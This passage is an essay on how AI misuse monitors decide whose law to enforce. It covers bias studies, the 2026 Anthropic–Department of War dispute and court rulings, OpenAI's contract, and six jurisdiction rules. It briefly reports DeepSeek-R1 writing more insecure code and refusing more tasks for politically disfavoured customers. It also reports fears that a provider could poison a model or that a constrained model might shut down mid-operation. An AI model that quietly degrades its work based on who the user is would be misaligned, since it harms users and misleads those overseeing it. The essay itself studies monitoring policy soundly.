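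More varied training data can narrow the gap. In *PolyGuard*, also from 2025, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, and it outperformed existing open and commercial classifiers by 5.5%. Both teams tested their own products, partly on prompts they had assembled themselves, so an independent test might find smaller gains.

There is less direct evidence on whether models judge legality correctly by country. *SafeWorld* (Yin et al., 2024), a benchmark of 2,342 questions about the laws and customs of 50 countries, found that models of the time struggled to give accurate, locally appropriate answers. *SafeLawBench* (Cao et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about safety and the law. The average score was 68.8%, and no model exceeded 80.5%.

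Those models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. But a monitor has to establish the facts, which a multiple-choice question supplies, and then work out which country's law applies. Its answers may also be inconsistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme reported in 2025 that three leading models sometimes named different winners when asked the same question about a legal dispute more than once, even on settings meant to remove randomness. A monitor with this flaw could give two users different rulings on the same request under the same law.

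A model's political judgements vary with its developer and the language it is used in. Buyl and colleagues asked nearly 20 models to describe about 4,000 political figures, then rated how favourable each description was. Models from different regions described different figures favourably, and a single model's judgements changed with the language of the question. In a 2026 study of political censorship, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%.

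American and European models have national biases too. In 2025, Jensen and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and China's Qwen2, on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, varying the countries involved. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The bias didn't simply favour the developer's own country, so choosing a monitor from a friendly state wouldn't reliably remove it.

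In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike ran an experiment closer to the work of a misuse monitor. It gave DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks and varied the details about the customer. The model wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive details, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It refused 45% of the tasks for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, including Chinese ones, but the experiment is simple enough for other researchers to repeat.

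None of these political studies tested a deployed misuse monitor, and a provider may train its monitor to behave differently from the underlying model. The provider can test whether a customer's country affects the monitor's decisions by submitting the same request many times, changing only the country, and comparing how often the monitor flags it.

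## When the user is a government

A government can prove its identity more easily than a freelance security tester can, so it would pass most identity checks. But its approval of a use may be weaker evidence that the use is legitimate than an employer's approval of a security test. The employer is consenting to an attack on its own network. A government that approves surveillance is usually consenting on behalf of people it hasn't asked, and it can also rewrite the law that applies to it.

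A state's use of AI can be legal under its own law, have democratic authority, or respect the rights of the people it affects, and it can do any of these without the others. An elected minister who has a journalist tracked without the warrant the law requires has a mandate from voters but is breaking the law. An unelected junta can make the same tracking legal by decree. An elected parliament could pass a law to track every member of a religious minority, which would be legal and democratic but violate their rights. Foreigners are especially exposed, because they have no vote and the law often protects them less than it protects citizens.

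Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to adapt its terms for certain governments to suit the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The policy doesn't specify which governments qualify, and Anthropic itself judges whether the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. In 2026 the company had a dispute with its own government over such terms.

### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms that applied to the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

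In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a model can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but he opposed them mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to run them.

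Anthropic is better placed to judge the weapons question than the surveillance one, because a provider knows a lot about how its model fails but has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said the department wanted neither use. The Maryland radio station WFMD quotes him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. If so, a contract limited to lawful uses would already forbid it. But Amodei was worried about surveillance that is still legal, such as analyzing purchased records, so the two sides disagreed about how much "lawful" would exclude.

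On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated his company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

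At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

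### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had used two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the definition was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

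Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic said that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government offered no evidence against this account. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future model. Lin found no basis for this suspicion beyond the company's questions and public criticism.

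Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise or whether the surveillance it feared would be legal. She left the department free to buy AI elsewhere and rejected a separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. The department had decided to exclude Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act covers risks from "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American company than a statute about adversaries is.

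*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad. Lin had drawn a different conclusion from similar evidence. In one incident, a public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned a military use but did nothing to stop it.

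The majority gave more weight to what could go wrong in combat. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. He also held that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation, and that the company had received fair notice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

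The D.C. Circuit held that the department could lawfully keep Claude out of its own information systems, including where contractors would integrate it. It did not hold that every use the department might want is legitimate, or that a company has to sell to the department. Lin's decision against the government-wide ban and the wider boycott rested on other claims.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

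Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's petition, which says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a public case record, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

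If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, an American provider can still define misuse more strictly than the law does, but the government may treat that definition as a security risk.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Trump's ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces parts of the contract. The company lists nearly the same two limits as Anthropic and adds one against high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract lets the department use the model for "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused.

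The weapons clause says the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The department's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but does not ban them. The clause therefore adds little to the rules the department already has to follow, including some it wrote itself.

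OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model, which it offers only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This argument is persuasive for a missile that might lose its radio link, but less so for a drone that stays connected.

The original surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added term that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data it buys. This addresses Amodei's main example. But the word "intentionally" may still allow the use of information about Americans that officials collect while watching someone else, as happens under section 702. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security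 Agency, would need a new contract to use the service.

#### Who interprets "lawful", and who runs the classifiers

The contract extracts OpenAI has published do not name anyone to settle disagreements about what is lawful. The department's lawyers would presumably decide first, and a court might never hear about a classified operation. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so that later changes to those rules could not loosen the contract's limits. But in the extracts, only the weapons directive has an issue date. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms.

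OpenAI would first have to find out about a violation, so it matters who runs the monitor. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety system, runs and updates the classifiers itself, and has security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic had much less ability to check. The monitor in Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, recorded risk scores for prompts but could not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores. The department could have broken both of Anthropic's limits without the company noticing.

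Running the classifiers doesn't resolve every dispute either. Suppose an analyst asks the model to match a million phone locations to names. A classifier can recognise the task, but the request may not show whether the phones belong to Americans or what legal order covers the search. If OpenAI's classifier blocks a search that the department's lawyers consider lawful, the department can cite "all lawful purposes" while OpenAI cites its discretion over the safety system. The published text doesn't make clear which side would win.

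*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. They cover agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements contain a clause on sharing information in both directions, so these companies were more closely involved than an ordinary software seller.

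Many of the pages are heavily redacted. One contract covers OpenAI's work on classified networks, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. So the public can't fully compare what the companies agreed to, and has to rely partly on OpenAI's own account of why its safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's.

### Who should decide

#### Elected governments

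The case for leaving the decision to elected governments starts with accountability, since voters can replace a president but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the institute's brief supporting the government. The brief argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must control the conduct of war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't want to sabotage anything.

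An army that buys models from four companies could end up with four definitions of misuse, and commanders would have to remember which tasks each model will help with.

But voters can't judge a secret programme, and they may not know that a new use is legal until it is well established. The argument also doesn't apply to unelected governments. Even a clear mandate to do something doesn't entitle a government to any particular company's help.

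#### Providers that refuse

When a provider refuses to take part, the government still decides the policy and can buy another model. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to one of them.

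An AI company's refusal is easiest to defend before anyone depends on its product. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A unit under attack would hardly have time to wait for the company's permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, but a government has good reason to want exceptions settled in advance.

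Refusal may also protect nobody if a competitor takes the work, as OpenAI did the day after Anthropic refused. But the public argument may have helped lead OpenAI and the department to add the surveillance wording on 2 March.

#### Neither side alone

A legislature could set public limits that apply whichever company supplies the model, and require a judge or another independent body to approve the most intrusive uses. The provider would keep its right to refuse, and would see enough of how the model was used to know whether the customer was following the terms. Privacy International, a campaign group, supports part of this approach in *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* It wants governments to regulate the trade in personal data rather than rely on secret contracts or on an AI that is supposed to detect illegal processing.

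The drawback is that legislation is slow. Amodei notes that both parties in Congress have opposed government purchases of Americans' data, yet the practice remains legal. Companies and government departments still have to sign contracts while legislators debate.

The dispute nevertheless supports this arrangement better than the others. Anthropic's limits lasted only as long as its contract, and OpenAI's depend on a text that outsiders can't read in full. A statute would bind the department whichever supplier it chose. Until there is one, a provider can reasonably refuse a use, as long as it does so openly and before lives depend on the model.

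### People outside the country

Anthropic's surveillance limit protected Americans, and OpenAI's protects "U.S. persons and nationals". Neither limit would stop an agency from using a model to sort through the phone calls of everyone in Lagos. Amodei expressly supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Privacy International objects that these companies sell their products worldwide but treat non-Americans as "acceptable collateral". It also argues that mass surveillance threatens people whatever their nationality.

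Defenders of the distinction can point out that a government has more power over people at home. It can arrest them, take away their jobs or use what it learns to win the next election, so domestic surveillance threatens democracy in a way that foreign surveillance usually doesn't. This is a good reason to give domestic surveillance special attention, but surveillance can also do serious harm to people abroad. A state might use it to kill a foreigner in an air strike or to punish a refugee's family.

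Another reply is that every capable state spies abroad, and a state that stopped would learn of attacks too late. That justifies watching a suspected bomb-maker or a hostile army, but it doesn't obviously justify collecting everyone's calls in case some prove useful.

Foreigners' own governments can also protest on their behalf and pass laws to protect their data. But a small state may have little influence over a large one, and two allies can each spy on the other's citizens and exchange the results. And someone fleeing persecution may be in more danger from their own government than from a foreign one.

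The replies support foreign intelligence against particular targets better than they support mass surveillance. A provider could therefore permit properly authorised searches for named suspects abroad but refuse to help monitor whole populations anywhere. American agencies would get less from such a contract than from their current ones, and might well buy from another provider.

### The same act by four states

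Suppose an intelligence service asks a model to search the phone records of everyone in the capital for signs of secret meetings. The table shows whether each of three possible rules would permit this request from the American, French, Chinese and Malian governments.

| Rule | United States | France | China | Mali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit it if the state's own law does | Partly: agencies can buy some location data without a warrant | Partly: the prime minister can authorise automated searches for signs of terrorism | Probably | Probably not without a court order |
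| Permit it if an elected government approves | Yes | Yes | No | No: the army took power in a coup |
| Never permit searches of a whole population | No | No | No | No |

The legality rule may favour China over Mali because Chinese law restrains the security services less. A monitor that followed the rule would reward states for weaker safeguards. It would flag the Malian phone platform only because, on Anthropic's account, the consultant had designed the platform to get around the law.

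The election rule avoids that result, but it would let America and France search everybody's records. If it also covered narrower searches, it would stop Mali from using a model to find a single bomb-maker. It also doesn't protect foreigners, since Malians can't vote in French elections.

A ban on searching whole populations applies equally to all four states. For narrower searches, a provider could require an independent judge's approval in every country. The Chinese and Malian governments would find that condition harder to meet, because their courts rarely restrain the security services. Any difference in treatment would then result from their institutions rather than their relations with Washington. The United States has a better claim to meet the condition, since a company sued its defence department and won in one court. But Lin found that the government had punished a critic, which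 shows that an elected government can fail such a test too.

Existing practice is less consistent. Anthropic banned the consultant whose platform let Mali's intelligence service monitor Malians. But its terms for the American military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and prohibited mass surveillance only of Americans. Read literally, those terms might have let an American agency use Claude to search the same Malians' calls, although there is no public evidence that any agency did. Anthropic could defend the difference by citing American courts and elections, but those give Malians little say. To apply one rule to both governments, Anthropic would have to write its conditions for government customers into its policy and accept that the American government might not meet them.

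## Six rules for choosing whose definition applies

A monitor has seconds to act on a request, so a provider that serves many countries has to decide in advance whose definition of misuse to apply. It could adopt any of six rules. Below, a state is "concerned" if the user is there, the provider is based there, or people directly affected by the use live there.

1. Home-law rule: block a use if the law of the provider's home state forbids it.
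2. User-location rule: block a use if the law of the place where the user is forbids it.
3. Strictest-law rule: block a use if any state concerned forbids it.
4. All-forbid rule: block a use only if every state concerned forbids it.
5. Human rights rule: block a use if it interferes with someone's rights in a way that international human rights law does not allow, whatever national law provides.
6. Agreed-list rule: block a use only if it is on a list that states have adopted by treaty or that a joint body keeps for them.

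Whichever rule a provider adopts, it still has to obey governments that can punish it, and it may refuse more requests under its own usage policy. The rule only determines which outside prohibitions the monitor enforces.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which proposes designing AI systems to follow the law, also lists server location as a possible basis for choosing which country's law applies. This is a weak basis, because a provider can quickly move its computing to another country. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice.

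### One request under all six rules

An analyst at the interior ministry of state A has a month of location records for 40,000 phones that were in the capital's main square on one afternoon. The analyst asks a model run from state B to match the phones to names in A's national identity register. About 2,000 of the phones belong to citizens of A who live in state C and were visiting, so their records also show where they went after returning home.

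The three states' laws differ:

- A permits the match if a minister signs for it, and a minister has signed.
- B forbids companies to help identify people from location records without a court order, and no court has issued one.
- C forbids anyone, including a foreign government, to track people in C without the approval of a court there. Nobody has asked for it.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
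| Home law | Block | B requires a court order |
| User location | Allow | A accepts the minister's signature |
| Strictest law | Block | B and C both forbid the match |
| All forbid | Allow | A permits it |
| Human rights | Cannot decide | The request doesn't reveal the purpose or the safeguards |
| Agreed list (using the UN's cybercrime treaty) | Cannot decide | The answer depends on how the ministry got the records from C |

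The analyst hasn't said whether there was a bombing in the square that afternoon or a peaceful demonstration, and the human rights rule would treat the two very differently. A provider that adopts this rule therefore also needs a default for what the monitor does while it waits for the facts. If the default is to allow the request, the ministry will have its names before anyone reviews the case.

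The provider might try to satisfy C by leaving out the 2,000 people who live there. But the surest way to identify their phones is to look up the owners' addresses in the register, which is the match C forbids.

### Following one state's law

The home-law rule assumes that a provider should answer to the government with the most power over it, and that its staff can learn one legal system thoroughly but not two hundred. It also treats every user the same. But users in other countries have no say in that law, and it may protect them less than it protects people at home, as American surveillance law does. If B repealed its requirement for a court order, people in A and C would lose that protection even though neither country had changed its own law.

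Defenders of the home-law rule can reply that other states are free to set conditions for selling in their markets, and that a dissatisfied user can choose a provider from another country. This reply is fair in the analyst's case, but the 40,000 phone owners didn't choose the provider and can't switch.

The case for the user-location rule is that people should obey the law of the place they are in, and can be expected to know it. The rule also respects differences between countries on matters such as blasphemy or gambling. But it makes a provider enforce foreign criminal law, which courts generally refuse to do. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Under this rule, an American company would flag an essay about the king by a student in Thailand, even though no American judge would punish the student for it.

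The best reply is that geoblocking, as in the speech cases, leaves Canadians free to write the essay. That reply fails when the effects cross a border, as they do for the 2,000 people in C. A provider could also apply the law of the place where the effects occur, but it would then need a further rule for when the two laws conflict.

### How the strictest-law and all-forbid rules scale

Supporters of the strictest-law rule argue that each state has a right to protect the people in its territory. They add that wrongly refusing a request usually does less damage than wrongly helping with it, and that a provider which obeys every prohibition can't be punished for breaking one. But it could still be punished for refusing, since some states require cooperation with their intelligence services and blocking statutes can forbid refusals based on foreign sanctions.

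The all-forbid rule rests on consent. If every state concerned already forbids an act, blocking it imposes nobody's values on anyone else.

The two rules move apart quickly as more states become involved. Suppose each of *n* states forbids an act with probability *p*, independently of the others. The strictest-law rule allows the act only if none of them forbids it, and the all-forbid rule blocks it only if all of them do:

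chance that the strictest-law rule blocks = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

chance that the all-forbid rule blocks = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2, the results are:

| States concerned | Strictest-law rule blocks | All-forbid rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | about 1 in 10 million |

With ten states, then, the first rule blocks nearly everything and the second almost nothing, although each state forbids only a fifth of acts.

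#### Why real laws are correlated

States' laws are not really independent of each other, because states copy each other, inherit codes from former colonial powers, join the same treaties and face the same crimes. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty opened for signature in 2001, had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* notes that the convention also served as a model for many national and regional laws. If one party to it forbids breaking into a server, the others very probably do too.

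A simple way to include this is to sort acts into two groups. Suppose an eighth of acts are widely condemned, like ransomware, and each state forbids any one of them with probability 0.9. Each state forbids any one of the other acts with probability 0.1. The average probability that a state forbids an act is still 0.2. But with ten states, the strictest-law rule blocks 69% of acts instead of 89%, and the all-forbid rule blocks 4.4% (about 1 in 23) instead of 1 in 10 million.

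Correlation therefore keeps the all-forbid rule from being useless, but the rule still catches only 35% of the widely condemned acts, because a single dissenting state among the ten lets an act through. A rule that required eight of the ten to agree would catch 93% of them and almost none of the other acts.

The strictest-law rule looks better than before, but more than four-fifths of the acts it blocks in this model still come from the group that most states permit. Its supporters can answer that fewer states should count. If a state is concerned only when people there face serious and direct harm, most requests will involve one or two laws instead of ten. That works well for an attack on a hospital, but not all governments will accept it. Hong Kong's security law, for example, applies worldwide, and a monitor that applied it that way would treat Hong Kong as concerned in every political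 leaflet.

The worst problem with the all-forbid rule is that a government could authorise its own operation and be sure that no monitor would stop it. In the phone example, the state that wants the names is also the state whose permission defeats the rule. A provider could fix this by ignoring a state's permission when that state is itself the user. Only B and C would then count, and since both forbid the match, the rule would block it.

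### Dual criminality

Criminal lawyers have long used a two-state version of the all-forbid rule called dual criminality, under which one state helps another investigate or punish an act only if the act is a crime in both. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, relies on dual criminality in several places, but not consistently. The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces the convention's text.

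Under the convention, dual criminality depends on the conduct, whatever each country calls the offense. If one country calls an act "computer trespass" and another calls it "theft of data", the requirement is met as long as both punish what the person did. An AI provider comparing national laws would also need to compare the conduct each law punishes.

How much dual criminality matters depends on the kind of help:

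- For extradition, the offence must normally be a crime in both states, although a state whose law allows it may hand someone over anyway.
- For searching and disclosing data, a state may refuse because the act is legal at home, but it may also choose to help.
- For preserving data, so that nobody deletes it before a full request arrives, states may not generally insist on dual criminality. A state that requires it for disclosure can reserve the right to refuse preservation too, but not for the convention's own offences.

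Cooperation on electronic evidence also extends beyond cybercrime to any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy carries up to fifteen years. Suppose Thailand and Sweden both ratify, and a Thai student living in Stockholm uses a Swedish company's model to summarise criticism of the royal family's finances. Thailand could ask Sweden for the student's chat logs. Under the convention's default terms, Sweden could refuse because the summary is legal there, though it would not have to. It could also refuse if it had substantial grounds to believe that Thailand wanted to punish a political opinion. In the meantime, unless Sweden had made a reservation or had another valid reason not to, it would have to ensure the logs were preserved for at least 60 days, twice as long as OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs by default.

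Nineteen organisations objected to this breadth in Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). They pointed out that many governments impose such sentences for criticism, protest, same-sex relationships or investigative journalism, and urged states not to join. They asked states that signed anyway to make all cooperation conditional on dual criminality. That condition would protect the student in Stockholm, but not someone in Bangkok, whom Thailand can prosecute without Sweden's help, or a critic who has fled to a country that also punishes criticism.

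### A list that states have agreed

The convention is also the closest thing to a worldwide list of computer misuse. Its offences include illegal access and interception, damaging data or systems, trading in tools for those crimes, fraud, child sexual abuse material and sharing intimate images without consent. A supporter of the agreed-list rule would argue that states consented to these prohibitions, that anyone can read them, and that a provider applying them is not making foreign policy.

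The UN cybercrime convention isn't in force, however. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories on 4 December but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The United States, home of many of the largest AI providers, has not signed. Support has still grown quickly. The United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories in July, and India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway signed in September.

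Even the three states that have ratified the UN cybercrime convention, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, don't accept the same list of offences. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* reproduces their reservations. Qatar rejects the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which it considers contrary to Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values. Qatar's national laws on these subjects still apply, but it has not accepted the treaty's definitions. The database records no formal objection from any other state.

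Azerbaijan treats illegal access as a crime only if the intruder breaks through security measures to obtain data or for another dishonest purpose. If a curious student has a model look through an unprotected server and changes nothing, the student may have committed the convention's offence without breaking Azerbaijani law. The convention expressly allows states to narrow the offence in this way. It also lets them limit the ban on child sexual abuse material to depictions of existing people, so states that disagree about banning drawings can all join.

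Some offences depend on authority as well. The convention covers making an attack tool with intent to commit a crime, but exempts authorised testing.

In the phone example, matching records to a register is not an offence on the list. The list does include illegal interception, which means capturing private transmissions "without right". The ministry might have bought the records from C or obtained them by breaking into a phone company there. If it intercepted them under an order from its own minister, A would regard the order as giving it the right to do so, and C would not. The convention doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it leaves legal defences to national law and lets several states claim jurisdiction over the same act. States investigating the act at the same time are expected to consult each other.

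#### What states want to add

The main objection to an agreed list is that its contents depend on who negotiates it. Russia began the process that led to the convention. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, it wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got one about hacking and fraud. Russia is now preparing to ratify it with reservations.

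States will meet in January to discuss a supplementary protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. It would also make companies that supply advertising, technical support or payment services potentially liable if they should have known that customers were using those services for crime. Russia's draft covers extremism, offences involving historical content and criminal uses of AI, and has a catch-all clause for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. If states adopted either proposal, a monitor following the agreed-list rule might have to block political speech because a treaty forbade it.

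Others want a shorter list. Norway opposes new offences where using a computer doesn't materially change the nature, scale or impact of the act. Britain would first ask whether the convention is insufficient, and then whether other international agreements leave a real gap. Those tests would exclude much of the Russian draft. They also suggest the best defence of the agreed-list rule, which is that few states will dispute a short list. A provider could therefore enforce it everywhere and use another rule for everything else. But it would need that other rule often, because rival governments will never agree to list most disputed uses.

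### The human rights tests

The human rights rule starts from the idea that people have the same basic rights wherever they live, so a monitor shouldn't protect B's citizens and ignore C's. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, has more than 170 parties. It protects privacy and free expression but allows governments to restrict both. Courts and UN bodies judge most of these restrictions by three tests.

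*Legality* requires a public law precise enough for people to foresee how officials may use it. A's statute might pass if it names the crimes that justify a search and limits how long the ministry keeps the results. A secret decree allowing searches "in the national interest" would fail.

*Necessity* requires that there be a legitimate aim, such as public safety, and no less intrusive way to achieve it. After a bombing, investigators might be able to start with the few hundred phones that passed the spot where someone left the bomb. If so, they wouldn't need all 40,000 names.

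*Proportionality* means comparing the harm to people's rights with the benefit. Identifying everyone near a bomb and promptly deleting the names of the uninvolved might be proportionate, but building a permanent file on everyone who attended a demonstration would not be.

These tests settle some cases. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said that laws should not punish an insult more severely solely because of who was insulted. A provider applying that view would not enforce Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, but the user-location rule would require it to.

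In other cases the tests leave a lot of discretion. The same committee upheld France's conviction of a Holocaust denier in 1996, but stated in 2011 that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant. A provider deciding whether to enforce Germany's ban could cite either the 1996 decision or the 2011 statement. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. The court did not forbid all bulk interception. By its standard, A's ministry would probably need more than a minister's signature, but the ruling binds A only if A is a party to the European convention.

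The monitor also lacks the facts to judge whether a less intrusive search would work. That depends on what the police already know, and they may have good reasons not to tell a foreign company.

Critics of the human rights rule argue that it gives companies a judge's powers under the cover of international law. Human rights treaties bind states, and the UN's 2011 principles asking businesses to respect human rights are not binding. Some governments also resist applying human rights to cybercrime at all. Global Initiative (2024), a research group on organised crime, recorded that Iran opposed explicit references to human rights treaties in the draft cybercrime convention, with the support of thirteen states, including China, Russia and India.

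The final text nevertheless requires states to respect human rights and includes proportionality among its safeguards, but it leaves the details to national law and calls for independent review only "as appropriate". The organisations that signed the Human Rights Watch statement considered this too weak.

The best reply to the critics is that every rule requires judgement, and under these tests a provider must at least explain its own. Meta's Oversight Board already applies them in published decisions. A provider that blocked the analyst could state which test the request failed and what evidence would change its decision. The ministry could then produce a judge's order or a narrower list of phones. Under the home-law rule, the provider could tell the ministry only that B forbids the match.

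### Identities, jurisdiction labels and machine-readable rules

Some engineers and lawyers hope to make these choices easier by attaching legal information to AI agents. An agent's request would carry a digital identity showing who runs the agent, a label showing which country's law applies, and perhaps the law itself in a form software can check.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents, service accounts and other machine identities outnumber human ones in businesses by more than 80 to 1. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legal person, along with machine-readable legal documents that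 software checks each time the agent acts. These documents could include the legislation and court rulings in force at that moment. They list practical testing of the scheme among their open questions.

To determine jurisdiction, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests combining the user's location with information about the customer and any contract that names a governing law. The system would then look up the rules in a regularly updated legal database. However, a single jurisdiction label could mislead it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the court that may hear a case from the law that governs it. A court in one country may decide a contract dispute under another country's law, so a label reading "Jurisdiction: B" might refer to either the court or the law.

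Several projects make the rules machine-readable. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a standard file that lists what an agent may and may not do, when it must ask a person, and which exceptions expire. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) turns duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, into checks on an agent's whole sequence of actions. These checks catch problems that no single message would reveal, such as when an agent properly opens a patient's file and later emails part of it to someone with no right to see it.

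Before software can apply a law, somebody has to translate it into rules the software can check. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) observes that existing tools start only after experts have converted the text into logic, and uses language models to do more of that work. A model can turn "delete within 24 hours" into a check fairly easily. It could also copy out "strictly necessary", but that wouldn't make the standard any easier to check. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a system for controlling companies' agents, rightly treats legal requirements as a reason to keep records and allow review, not as evidence that software can determine whether an action is legal.

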